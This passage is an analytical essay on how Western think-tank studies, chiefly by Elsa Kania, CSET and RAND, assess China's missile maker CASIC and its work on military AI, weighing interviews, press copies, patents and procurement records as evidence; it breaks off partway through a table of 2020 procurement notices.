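# CASIC in Western studies of Chinese military AI

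## What CASIC is and who studies its work on AI

The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC) is a state-owned group and China's largest maker of missiles. It mainly builds air defense missiles, cruise missiles and solid-fuel rockets, but also makes radars, drones, satellite equipment and special-purpose vehicles. Since 2017, American research institutes have named CASIC among the organizations working on weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), usually in a sentence or a table row within a much longer study of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). These mentions are based on engineers' speeches, patents, journal papers and procurement notices, which vary considerably in their strength as evidence.

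CASIC belongs to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that holds the central government's companies. According to SASAC's *China aerospace science and industry Group* (2016), a short official profile, the group answers directly to the central government, grew out of the Defense Ministry's Fifth Academy of 1956, and owns seven academies. China Daily's *China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation Limited (CASIC)* (2019), an entry in a directory of central state companies, calls it a "hi-tech military company." In 2017 it had about 146,000 employees and revenue of $34 billion. It also had more than 620 subordinate companies and institutes, so a document from one of them may not carry the name CASIC.

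An "academy" in this industry is a large division with its own design offices, laboratories, and line of weapons. The Second Academy makes air defense missiles, from long-range systems to shoulder-fired ones. The Third Academy designs cruise missiles and is the part of CASIC that matters most in the writing on AI. In *Battlefield Singularity*, the analyst Elsa Kania (2017) cites one of its engineers on the future of missiles and lists its drone research institute among the bodies studying swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own movements. She writes "Third Academy" in one passage and "Third Institute" in the other, but these are almost certainly the same body, since the Chinese word allows both translations.

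The other unit to watch is the Overall Design Institute of Hubei Aerospace Technology Research Academy, also called the "CASIC 9th Overall Design Department", in Hubei province in central China. It appears in a table of organizations that bought AI-related equipment in 2020. In the Chinese missile industry, an overall design department sets the requirements for a complete system and fits the parts together. Kania's missile engineer worked in the equivalent department of the Third Academy, so both units would be responsible for turning a decision to put AI into a missile into a specification.

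CASIC reorganizes these divisions from time to time. China Economic Review reported the merger of several units, including a Nanjing institute for electronic aerospace defense, into a new information-technology academy that was to supply weapons for "IT-based warfare". Unit names can reflect the military's current vocabulary, so a new name is weak evidence of a new weapon.

### CASIC and CASC

The government created CASIC and the similarly named China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) on July 1, 1999, by splitting the China Aerospace Corporation in two. According to New Space Economy's *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation* (2025), CASC took space systems, launch vehicles and strategic missiles, while CASIC took air defense systems and cruise missiles. Both are headquartered in the same district of Beijing.

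The line between them is less clean than the split suggests. CASC's range, in China Services Info's *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC)*, runs from satellites and crewed spacecraft to "strategic and tactical missiles", and both groups make drones. One boundary does seem firm: CASC states that it is the only Chinese manufacturer of intercontinental nuclear missiles, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *China Aerospace Science and Technology (CASC)*, a profile by a campaign against investment in nuclear arms. Numbers are no help in telling the two apart, because both groups number their units. CASC has a Ninth Academy, two of whose institutes the US Commerce Department placed on its export blacklist in 2022, and this is a different body from CASIC's ninth design department in Hubei. (CASI, one letter shorter again, is the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air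 Force think tank.)

A reader who confuses CASIC with CASC can credit CASIC with CASC's work on military AI, for which there is far more evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) lists 82 contracts for CASC and its subsidiaries in its table of 2020 buyers, and five for CASIC's Hubei institute. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) counts CASC among the three state-owned companies that won the most AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, and describes the work of its drone subsidiaries at some length. It discusses CASIC as a partner of other organizations, such as Tsinghua University. The Rainbow combat drones that recur in this literature are also CASC's, as is the D3000, a design for an uncrewed warship that Kania describes.

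### What "intelligent" means

The studies place CASIC's work within a program that the PLA calls intelligentization (智能化), officially the last of three phases of modernization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, give the clearest account of the sequence. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means using information technology to draw data from those weapons and connect them. Once many modern weapons are producing more data than people can handle, intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate the weapons and speed up decisions. For a cruise missile, the steps would be roughly to acquire the missile, link it to a network, and let onboard software make choices that an operator used to make or that were preset in a flight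 plan.

The phases overlap. The PLA made mechanization a priority in the 1980s and announced only in 2020 that it had "basically achieved" it. Informatization has been the dominant effort since the 1990s, with 2027 as the target year for a fully mechanized and informatized force. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, intelligentization first appeared in China's 2015 defense white paper, but Kania traces CASIC's interest in "missile intelligentization" to the early 2000s. An early CASIC paper with that word in its title therefore does not show that the company was carrying out the PLA's later program.

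The meaning of "intelligentization" has also changed over time. In 2017 Kania reported that a PLA general described it as the third stage of informatization, after "digitalization" and "networkization". By 2020 Xi Jinping, China's leader, was listing it as a step separate from informatization. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) defines it broadly, as the use of AI "and other advanced technologies" for defense, which would include much that is not AI. In a 2021 journal article, Kania acknowledged that the concept is hard to define precisely, that PLA authors use it somewhat inconsistently, and that her own understanding of it had changed since she first wrote about it.

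The PLA has a formal definition of the weapon, if not of the program. Kania reports that its official dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". Such a weapon, for example a military robot, often consists of systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out the mission. The Chinese word for "automatically" here is 自动, whereas Kania's report gives 自主 for a drone that takes off and lands "autonomously". The definition therefore requires a weapon to find and hit its target without help, but not to learn or set its own goals. A missile that homes in on a ship already does much of this, and whether it qualifies depends on what counts as AI.

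There is no agreement, in China or outside it, on what counts as AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the US Defense Department's definition covers decades-old autopilots and signal processing as well as modern deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data. They add that Chinese defense engineers often conflate "unmanned" and "autonomous". Because they could not separate the two from contract titles, they chose a broad definition and counted most equipment that its buyers called "intelligent". The items in their sample with listed prices range from an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm for about $1,300 to a $3 million platform for managing drone data. Kania's definition is also broad and includes expert systems, which apply rules written by people. When a source calls a CASIC missile "intelligent", the word alone could therefore refer to an autopilot, a target-recognition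 network or anything in between.

Military-civil fusion (军民融合), another recurring term, is China's policy of joining its civilian and defense sectors. It is meant to give the PLA access to the technology, money and talent of private companies and universities, and to expose the defense industry to more competition. McFaul and colleagues trace the policy to a 1978 program that pushed military factories into civilian production. Hu Jintao introduced the current version in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of defense policy.

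### The studies

Kania's work comes first. In February 2017 she testified on uncrewed systems and military AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where she was an adjunct fellow, published her *Battlefield Singularity*. She drew on Chinese press reports, government plans, academic articles, technical publications and patents, and presented the result as an initial baseline. She wrote more on the subject in a paper for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, and in the 2021 journal article.

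Since 2020, most of the work has come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Its *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) used journal articles to identify twelve uses of AI that interested Chinese military and defense-industry researchers, including "intelligent munitions". *Harnessed Lightning* (October 2021) used more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 to examine what the PLA and the state defense companies bought. CSET then returned to journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which examined the obstacles that Chinese experts saw.

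Since then, researchers have relied mainly on procurement documents. In September 2025, McFaul and colleagues studied award notices, which are published to name the winner of a contract. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, 2023 and 2024. In a request for proposals, a PLA unit describes what it wants before anyone has agreed to supply it. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick used these documents in the debate in Congress over AI chip exports, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

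Wang and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2026 from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long worked for the US military. They knew of CSET's work on contracts and deliberately took a different approach. They read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with ties to the PLA, along with officers' public statements and press reports.

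None of these works is about CASIC, and there seems to be no published study devoted to the company's work on AI. Kania's report covers it the most, but only in an entry in a list of swarm researchers and two paragraphs on missiles. This is probably partly because these works were written for American policymakers. Kania wanted to know how the PLA thinks about AI, and the CSET procurement studies focus on suppliers that US sanctions have missed. CASIC is a famous arms maker, and an executive order has barred Americans from investing in it since November 2020, so analysts searching for unknown suppliers have less reason to study it. The limited coverage is therefore a poor measure of how much AI work CASIC does.

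So little has been written about the company that a single sentence tends to matter a lot, and it helps to ask what its source shows. The source may show an intention, such as an engineer's remark about what future missiles will do. It may show an activity, either research (a paper or a patent) or a purchase. Or it may show a weapon that works, through a test with known results or use by a military unit.

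There are wide gaps between announced intentions, purchases and working weapons. A company that depends on military orders has good reason to describe its intentions in terms the military favors. A purchase is firmer evidence because someone has committed money, and Fedasiuk and colleagues argue that contract awards "signal supply and, ultimately, capability". But they also write that the PLA only "ostensibly" received the goods, and that its notices give very little technical detail. A contract for simulation software or a component may come several years and many failed attempts before a missile. On working weapons, Kania judged it "infeasible to evaluate the sophistication of reported advances" from the open sources she had, and Wang and colleagues caution that findings in academic journals might not represent what the PLA does in practice.

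## Public statements and state media

Under the heading "Missile Intelligentization", *Battlefield Singularity* takes most of its material on CASIC's missiles from one engineer, Wang Changqing. In 2016 he directed the General Design Department of the Third Academy, and he was also deputy director of a CASIC laboratory for guidance and control. Kania quotes his claim that the company's future cruise missiles will have "a very high level of AI and automation". He said commanders would be able to control the missiles in real time, use them in a "fire-and-forget mode", or give them more tasks in flight.

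None of these three ways of dividing the work between a missile and its operator requires AI in the modern sense. Real-time control leaves the decisions to a person and mainly needs a good data link. Adding a task in flight needs the same link, plus software that can plan a new route. A fire-and-forget missile finds its target after launch without further help, as some missiles had done for decades by 2016. Wang may have meant something more ambitious, such as a missile that can tell a warship from a tanker, but he does not say so in the quotation, which is entirely in the future tense.

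Kania's other source for Wang's views is a presentation called "The Application and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence in Cruise Missiles", in which he discussed AI for mission management, flight management, and "control and implementation". Kania does not define these terms. In ordinary engineering usage, mission management covers the missile's task and target, flight management covers its route, and control covers the fin and engine movements that keep it on that route. Mission management matters most for anyone worried about autonomous weapons, because software used for it could choose a target.

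According to Kania's summary, Wang also raised the possibility of missiles with a degree of "cognition" and the ability to learn. It is unclear from the summary what he meant, and there are at least two possibilities. Engineers could train a recognition network on stored images before the missile leaves the factory, which was already normal practice for civilian image recognition. Or the missile could change its own behavior during a flight, which would make it much harder for engineers to test and for commanders to trust.

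Kania treats these claims cautiously, writing "claimed" rather than "said". She finds them difficult to verify for lack of "credible technical details" but concludes that some progress is plausible. The strength of that conclusion depends on the sources in her endnotes.

### The sources in the endnotes

The quotation about future missiles comes from China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper. Zhao (2016), in *Nation's next generation of missiles to be highly flexible*, reported an interview with Wang on August 18, 2016. Wang mainly discussed modular design, a "plug and play" approach that would let commanders assemble a missile to suit the mission. Zhao compared it to a concept with interchangeable warheads, engines and guidance devices that the European company MBDA showed at the Paris Air Show a year earlier. AI takes up two short paragraphs. In the second, Wang says that Chinese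 engineers have studied AI in missiles for many years and lead the world in it, but he names no missile, test or result. Kania leaves out this boast, though it would have helped her readers judge the rest.

Wang spoke on the sidelines of the 2016 Hiwing Forum in Beijing, a meeting on AI and uncrewed equipment. The forum was probably CASIC's own event, since a later paper by Wang gives his employer as the "HIWING Technology Academy of CASIC", apparently another name for the Third Academy. The article's other two experts do not comment on the AI. One, an anonymous researcher at a Hiwing information institute and probably a colleague of Wang's, thought modular missiles promising but warned about their complexity and cost. The other, a magazine editor, worried that troops would take too long to assemble one.

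In her endnote, Kania adds that publication in English "indicates it was intended to reach a Western audience". The warning is fair, but the inference is weaker than it looks. China Daily publishes everything in English, so the language reflects the newspaper's readership, not a special decision about this story. Wang did choose to talk to that newspaper, and he or his employer may have wanted to impress foreign governments or possible customers. But the presentation has a Chinese title and presumably had a Chinese audience, and he made larger claims for AI in it than in the interview. If he was exaggerating, it was not only for foreigners, since a design department also has to persuade its own military to pay for the next missile.

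The presentation is the richer source but is harder to check. Kania cites a repost on a Chinese website, and her note gives no date, event or original publisher. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the repost was a transcript, a set of slides or someone else's summary. It is also unclear whether Wang gave the presentation before or after the interview, or perhaps at the same forum.

Her third source is a graduate-recruitment page for the Third Academy, which she cites for the academy's claim to expertise in AI and intelligent robotics. CASIC's academies train graduate students, and Wang himself took a master's degree at the Hiwing academy in 1998. Institutions present themselves favorably on recruitment pages, but the academy is trying to attract students and has little reason to bluff about missiles. If it asks for AI specialists, it probably has work for them. That work may not involve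 missiles, however, because the Third Academy also has a drone institute, and "intelligent robotics" fits drones at least as well as cruise missiles. Several years of such pages, with the number of places and the names of supervisors, would be much better evidence than one.

Kania concludes from these sources that it "does seem plausible" that China's defense industry has achieved "at least initial progress" on intelligent missiles and is working toward more. The claim of continuing work is well supported. A senior designer had described the work to two audiences, his academy was recruiting people with related skills, and a 2004 journal article suggests that the interest was not new.

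The part about progress also assumes that engineers with steady funding who work on a problem for more than a decade will make some progress. That seems reasonable, especially as Kania's broad definition of AI includes image recognition, so a modest improvement in a missile's target seeker would count. But Wang's interview does not make the assumption any more reasonable. His statements would not support a stronger claim, such as that CASIC has a missile that learns. Kania also moves in that sentence from CASIC to "the Chinese defense industry", which includes CASC and its missiles, so her conclusion could be true even if CASIC's own efforts had failed.

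### One interview in many newspapers

Kania cited the original China Daily article once. An analyst who searched the web for Chinese missiles and AI would find the same interview under at least ten names, and could easily think the story had several independent sources.

Reuters reported on Zhao's China Daily article the day it was published, crediting the newspaper. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the Reuters story, and a day later ran China Daily's own text as *Next generation missiles to be highly flexible* (2016). Reuters also supplied the text of the South China Morning Post's *China eyes artificial intelligence for 'fire-and-forget' cruise missiles*. The Press Trust of India distributed a version with the same quotations, which Business Standard published as *China developing next-gen flexible missile based on AI*. The reference site GlobalSecurity.org reposted Zhao's article but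 labeled it as coming from People's Daily Online, a different state outlet. IBTimes UK rewrote the story as *China building modular next-generation cruise missiles using artificial intelligence* (2016), and the Australian trade magazine PACE Today rewrote it as *Chinese cruise missiles to feature artificial intelligence*. None of these outlets seems to have talked to Wang or anyone else at CASIC.

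The story changed as it traveled, mostly in the direction of a more finished or more frightening weapon:

- Wang spoke of plans. IBTimes UK wrote that China "is building" the missiles and that its engineers were pushing ahead to make them a reality.
- In the interview, modular parts are what allow commanders to tailor a missile to a mission. Business Standard attributed the tailoring to AI.
- PACE Today told its readers that the missiles would guide themselves and "choose targets". Wang said nothing about choosing targets, and two of his three control modes keep a commander involved after launch.
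- Wang's boast about leading the world, near the middle of the original article, moved up to the line below the headline in the South China Morning Post, above a photograph of an existing cruise missile, the DH-10.

Reuters also got Wang's employer wrong. It called the company the "China Aerospace and Industry Corp", leaving out "Science", and described it as the main contractor for China's space program, which is CASC's role. An analyst who relied on the Reuters text could have mistaken Wang, a CASIC cruise missile designer, for a CASC employee.

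The strength of a claim like this therefore depends on how many people with knowledge of the matter made it independently, not on how many outlets reported it. Here there is only one such person, Wang, who also gave the presentation. A useful second source would be someone with no stake in the Third Academy's budget, such as a PLA officer who had watched a test or a rival designer at CASC.

### Wang's later paper and his removal

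Four years after the interview, Wang set out his views at greater length in *Advantage Competition of Air and Space in Artificial Intelligence Era* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2020), which a Chinese university journal published in English. The paper is an essay on future war and contains no experiments. According to the paper, Wang designed the study and wrote most of the text.

The paper is more specific about missiles than the interview is. It proposes using AI to improve guidance through "intelligent sensing", autonomous decisions and adaptive control, and to monitor heat and structural strain in flight so that a missile can fly closer to its physical limits. The monitoring would make a missile more "intelligent" without giving it any role in choosing targets, but newspapers rarely cover this kind of engineering.

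The paper's examples, however, are nearly all American. It cites the US military's long-range anti-ship missile as a weapon that searches for, identifies and selects its own target, the University of Missouri for AI that finds air defense sites in satellite images, and the University of Cincinnati for a program that plans air combat. It mentions no CASIC missile. Most of its 30 references are to American sources, and its six-part framework comes from a 2015 report by Paul Scharre, the American analyst who later wrote the preface to *Battlefield Singularity*. American analysts who read the CASIC designer's work to learn what China was planning were thus reading someone who had drawn on American analysts for his view of future war.

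This fits poorly with the 2016 claim that China led the world, but does not disprove it. A weapons designer is unlikely to publish his best work in a university journal, and foreign examples are a safe way to discuss a secret subject. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be careful with Wang, Xiao and Zhang's statement that "we have made preparations for the era of intelligent warfare". The paper shows what they thought desirable. It also contains an argument that suits their employer, that the contest for air and space is in a sense a contest between missiles.

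On December 27, 2023, China's top political advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, revoked the membership of three defense executives. One was a Wang Changqing of CASIC, according to *China ousts defence firm executives from top political body* (2023), an Agence France-Presse report in Hong Kong Free Press. The body's standing committee confirmed the decision the following March. According to Global Times' *Membership qualification of four political advisors revoked* (2024), this Wang was born in September 1972, has a doctorate in engineering and had been a senior executive at CASIC. He is very probably the missile designer, though neither report mentions the interview. The Wang who wrote the 2020 paper also has an engineering doctorate, and he took his first degree in 1995, which fits the date of birth.

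Nobody gave a reason for removing the three aerospace executives from China's top political advisory body. The Standard's *Top China Political Advisory Exiles Three Aerospace Executives*, a Bloomberg report, notes that the body can expel members for "serious violations" of its rules. It quotes Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, who saw the removals as further evidence of an investigation into corruption in procurement for the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. All three men had held senior posts at large contractors while Li Shangfu, the defense minister ousted that October, ran military procurement. Thomas's view is an interpretation of a pattern, and no published charge against Wang supports it.

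The wider purge is better documented. According to a Pentagon report quoted in Erickson (2025), the authorities had investigated or removed at least 26 current and former managers of state arms suppliers. The report wrongly dates the three removals to December 2024, a year after the press reported them, and later writers may well copy the error.

Wang's claims in 2016 were open to doubt because he offered no evidence for them, and they remain so for the same reason. His later removal from his political seat is not further evidence against what he said in the interview, since people can lose such seats for reasons unrelated to engineering. Even a finding of corruption would not have shown that the claims were false, because a company can pay bribes for a contract and still build a good missile.

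### Air shows, parades and later studies

Kania's account of drone swarms includes flight demonstrations, which are more convincing evidence than interviews. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2016, the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), another state-owned defense group, revealed that it had flown 67 small fixed-wing drones in formation under autonomous control. In June 2017 it flew 119, launching them with catapults. These flights make CETC's progress much easier to believe than CASIC's. Kania cites no comparable CASIC demonstration of missiles or swarms, and relies on publications and patents for the company's swarm research.

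Demonstrations also have weaknesses as evidence. News reports of the CETC flight included a computer-generated sequence of a swarm hunting down and destroying a missile launcher, which could lead viewers to think the real drones could do the same. When a private company flew 1,000 drones in Guangzhou in early 2017, Kania judged that both the sophistication of the display and its link to the military were unclear. Drones following a preset program can look much like drones responding to each other. To tell the difference, an observer would need to see what happens when a drone drops out or an obstacle appears, which air show organizers do not usually arrange.

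Parades are worse evidence for AI, although they can be good evidence for other things. *More Than Missiles*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, examines the parade of October 1, 2019, for the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic, where new systems made up 40 percent of the weapons on show. It calls the event "carefully choreographed" propaganda but still finds clues in it to how China plans to fight. Parades do seem to offer such clues through a missile's size, its launcher and its place in the force. But a missile whose target seeker uses machine learning looks the same as one whose seeker does not, whether it is on a truck or shown as a model at a trade show. An exhibit would count as evidence of AI only if somebody published how the missile performed against targets or decoys it had not encountered before.

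Later studies have not closed this gap. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings paper, Kania (2020) wrote that advances in weapons "described or advertised" as autonomous or intelligentized had so far built on China's existing strengths in uncrewed systems and missiles. She again found their sophistication difficult to evaluate. Her point about existing strengths concerns the defense industry as a whole, but it fits CASIC well. It also suggests that a first "intelligent" cruise missile would probably be a familiar airframe with better software, which outsiders would have trouble recognizing.

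The RAND study of March 2026 looks at military AI from the perspective of the PLA, CASIC's customer. PLA officers are not selling missiles, so they are more reliable sources than Wang on what the PLA wants from AI. People who have seen the missiles fly are better placed to judge whether CASIC can supply it, but none of them has published an account that these studies could use.

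## Technical papers and patents

Two of Kania's claims about CASIC depend on technical sources. She traces the company's interest in "missile intelligentization" to a 2004 journal article, and she lists one of its drone institutes among China's swarm researchers based on a patent search. Papers and patents usually contain more engineering than an interview like Wang Changqing's, and they have to satisfy editors or patent examiners. But they are still many steps away from a working missile, and Kania's notes omit some of those steps.

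### An article from 2004

Guan Shiyi's "Preliminary Exploration of Missile Intelligentization" appeared in the July 2004 issue of the Chinese journal *Tactical Missile Technology*. Kania cites it for the claim that Chinese research on the idea "appears to have continued consistently since then". Her endnote gives the author, title, journal and month but not Guan's employer, so a reader cannot tell why the article is evidence about CASIC rather than a university or a PLA institute. Guan may well have worked for CASIC, since employees of missile makers are likely to write for a missile journal. But unless that is confirmed, the article shows only that someone in China was writing about the subject.

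Even with the link, a single article cannot show thirteen years of consistent research. Showing that would require a series of papers, ideally counted by year and institute. The word "preliminary" also suggests that the article discusses ideas more than it reports tests. In 2004, "intelligent" probably meant expert systems, fuzzy logic or small neural networks, because deep learning did not become the main method for image recognition until the 2010s.

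Kania's 2020 Brookings paper has better evidence. It reports that the 35th Research Institute of CASIC's Third Academy began work in 2015 on recognizing targets with deep learning, on sensors that combine data from several radars, and on "deep neural network compression", which shrinks a trained network so that it needs less memory and power. A missile's small computer must produce an answer in a fraction of a second, so engineers who wanted to put a network on board would work on compression, though it would be just as useful for a drone. In 2016 the same team held a competition in classifying radar targets with AI, open to companies and universities, which suggests that the institute was serious about the problem and wanted outside help.

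These are still aims, as Kania writes that the institute was "pursuing breakthroughs" and gives no results. She also found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon". Some of the research she describes, such as the use of neural networks to guide hypersonic glide vehicles, has no stated tie to CASIC. Her wording also calls for caution, because she describes Wang's future missiles as having a high level of "automation" in her 2017 report but "autonomy" in this one.

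### From a patent to a weapon

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania lists CASIC and its drone institute among the organizations that "appear to be working on" swarms and on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The list also includes several institutes of the state-owned electronics group CETC, a robotics laboratory at the Harbin Institute of Technology, and three other universities. She says in an endnote that she compiled the list from patents on Google that used terms related to swarming, and she offers further sources on request.

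Kania does not give the search terms, the date of the search or the patents, so a reader cannot repeat the search or tell whether CASIC is on the list because of one patent or many. Elsewhere in the same report she does identify patents by title and date, including a CETC institute's method for detecting network intrusions. The list is also unranked, and she judged CETC's work on swarms the most prominent.

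A search might turn up a patent for keeping drones in formation after one of them loses its radio link. To conclude from this patent that CASIC has a swarming weapon, an analyst would need to be right about five things.

A patent search for "swarm intelligence" will return patents that have nothing to do with groups of drones, because the phrase is also the name of a family of mathematical methods, loosely modeled on ants and birds, that engineers use to plan routes or design antennas. The search will also miss some relevant patents, because Chinese authors have several words for the idea. Kania's own sources use 集群 (cluster), 蜂群 (bee swarm) and 编队 (formation). Patent offices can take up to 18 months to publish an application, so a search in 2017 would probably have missed some of the newest work.

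Next, the analyst has to identify each patent's owner. A search for CASIC's name will miss any patents that its companies and institutes file under their own names, and a careless search could also pick up patents from CASC.

Attributing a patent to its owner's parent company can also mislead, because CASIC includes so many organizations. The drone institute and the cruise missile designers both belong to the Third Academy, but a swarming patent from the institute is not evidence that the missile designers use the method or know about it. "CASIC works on swarms" is a fair summary of such a patent, but it can easily become a different claim, that CASIC is working on missiles that swarm.

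The purpose of a patented method can be unclear. A method for holding formation could serve a mapping survey, a light show or an attack on a ship, and people who draft patents tend to list as many uses as they can. Some filings do make the purpose clear. Reuters found one from Beihang University, known for military aviation research, that applies the Chinese language model DeepSeek to drone swarms' decisions when targeting "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft.

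The last inference, from purpose to capability, is the weakest. A patent examiner checks whether an invention is new, inventive and workable in principle, but nobody has to build it, so the formation method might have been tested only in simulation. Some of the documents in these studies are only applications, which an examiner may still reject. Reuters cautioned that patents "don't necessarily indicate operational technology" and could not establish whether all the products in its documents existed.

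A series of reasonable inferences can lead to a poor conclusion. If each of the five inferences hypothetically had an 80 percent chance of being right, and they were independent, all five would be right only about a third of the time. Kania stops well before the fifth. She infers from patents and papers that CASIC's drone institute was working on swarms, which is probably true, but does not claim that it had a swarm.

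Secrecy, on the other hand, can lead patent searches to understate a company's work. China, like the United States, keeps some defense patents secret, and a company can also protect an invention by never filing for a patent. A public search therefore finds only what the owner and the state were willing to reveal, and methods vital to a missile are among the least likely to appear. Comparing CASIC with CETC by counting patents is risky because a missile maker may have more to hide than an electronics group. A search that found no CASIC patents on target recognition would be weak evidence that the company was not working on it.

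### What Chinese engineers write about intelligent munitions

CSET has used technical writing for a different purpose, to learn what Chinese experts as a group think of military AI. For *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), it read 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense-industry engineers and academics, partly because critics can dismiss official statements as "cheap talk". It sorted the articles' arguments about how AI would affect military capabilities and the stability of nuclear deterrence.

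The experts expected AI to improve how forces detect, target and strike the enemy, mainly through intelligent munitions, drones and surveillance software. They also worried about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an enemy designs to cause errors in a neural network. CSET identified three main obstacles for the PLA: too little data, too few people with the technical knowledge and security clearances, and a shortage of advanced chips. It also found that the experts tended to overestimate American military AI. One of their main worries was the US long-range anti-ship missile, which Wang used as an example in his 2020 essay.

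*Giving Precision Munitions 'Eyes' and a 'Brain'* (Barker 2021) is based on 16 Chinese papers about recognizing military targets in images. Unlike most of the sources on CASIC, these papers contain test results. The neural networks tested generally identified military equipment correctly more than 85 percent of the time, and one picked out US military aircraft parked among civilian ones with about 92 percent accuracy. They did worse on targets close together and on small targets, which is a serious weakness for a missile because a distant target fills only a small part of the image.

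A parked aircraft in a satellite photograph is a much easier target than a moving ship that is using decoys. The researchers knew this, and several complained that they had too few pictures of military equipment. Barker suggests that deep learning could ease the shortage because it is "unsupervised", meaning that it does not need people to label the training images. He is mistaken about the two most popular programs in these papers, which normally learn from labeled images, so the shortage was probably harder to escape than he implies. Barker, who does not name CASIC, concludes that significant obstacles remained before the PLA could use AI to guide precision munitions.

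CSET returned to the obstacles to military AI in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Its researcher searched China's main database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022, found 130 relevant ones, and focused on the 59 that discussed these obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry 16, and academics outside the PLA 12. The other 11 mostly gave no affiliation.

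The complaints about data are the most striking. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, its exercises lack the intensity of combat, and one paper by naval academy authors said that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Other authors described problems that matter directly to a missile designer:

- Sensors have trouble telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters, and false targets can fool them.
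- An enemy who breaks into a weapon's computer system might be able to take control of it.
- Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and China lacks agreed standards for such tests.

One of the papers, on how to measure whether an "intelligent" missile seeker can resist jamming, appeared in *Tactical Missile Technology* sixteen years after Guan's article in the same journal. It calls for standard datasets for testing missiles that use AI. The shift from exploring an idea to asking how to test it is what one would expect if the field were progressing, but two articles are not enough to establish a trend.

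CSET's method probably makes the obstacles look somewhat larger than they are. The study treated recommendations for future work as evidence of present weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That inference is reasonable when the writer is an officer, but an engineer at a defense company may call for more research on seekers simply to win the contract.

CSET's study publishes its search terms, so readers can see what it probably missed. The terms paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", but not with "missile". An article with a title like Guan's would have qualified only if its abstract contained one of the listed pairs. The appendix also prints the Chinese word for "deterrence" next to the English "nuclear weapons", which may be only a typing error.

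### Whether any of the authors work for CASIC

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* never mentions CASIC. Its appendix lists the authors' seven most common employers, led by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology with 14 authors. The last four employers have four authors each, so a CASIC institute with one or two would not appear. Some listed names, such as the Shanghai Mechanical-Electronic Engineering Institute, do not identify a parent company. CASIC engineers could therefore be among the defense-industry authors, but the study offers no evidence that they are. The summary of the 2020 study does not name any author's employer.

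CETC is easier to find than CASIC. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2025 study of 140 Chinese articles in *International Affairs*, opens with a quotation from Wang Li of CETC, who urges China to catch up with the United States. Barker also quotes a Wang Li and describes the author as an employee of a state-owned technology company. The two are very likely the same person, and the quotations may come from the same paper, so both studies may be repeating one person's opinion, as the newspapers did with Wang Changqing's. The RAND study relies on PLA-linked journals, which probably favors officers over company engineers.

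### Patents in the newest studies

More recent work makes better use of patents. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin 2025) reports on a Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which the National University of Defense Technology and other military-linked universities mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States has barred from export to China since 2022. Another 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The PLA Rocket Force's engineering university had used A100s to train a system that finds targets in images taken from a distance.

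A patent is good evidence of which chips the inventors' laboratory used, whether or not the invention ever becomes a weapon. However, Reuters could not tell whether the chips had reached China before the ban. Its article covers the PLA, universities and NORINCO, a state-owned maker of army weapons, and does not mention CASIC. The Rocket Force university's patent is not evidence about CASIC either, even though the Rocket Force uses missiles.

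*Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, describes patents from a NORINCO institute, PLA bodies and a private contractor, but none from CASIC. It gives a title, date and link for each patent. The main example is the NORINCO institute's plan to train a language model on five kinds of intelligence data. Haver dates the application to December 2024 in the summary but to October in the main text, a discrepancy that readers can resolve by following the link. Haver does not judge whether the inventions work, and warns that those who develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

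An analyst could apply the same method to CASIC by searching for the Third Academy's institutes under their registered names, listing every patent by number, and checking which inventors also publish in missile journals. The results could show which engineers work on target recognition and when they started, but would not show what the missiles can do.

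## Procurement records and military-civil fusion

CSET's procurement studies offer evidence on two roles CASIC might play in military AI, as a buyer of equipment from other companies and as a supplier to the PLA.

### CASIC as a buyer in 2020

For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues began with the tenders that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020, and narrowed them down in four steps.

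| Stage | Notices |
|---|---|
| All tenders | 66,207 |
| Contract awards for equipment | 21,086 |
| Public awards | 18,354 |
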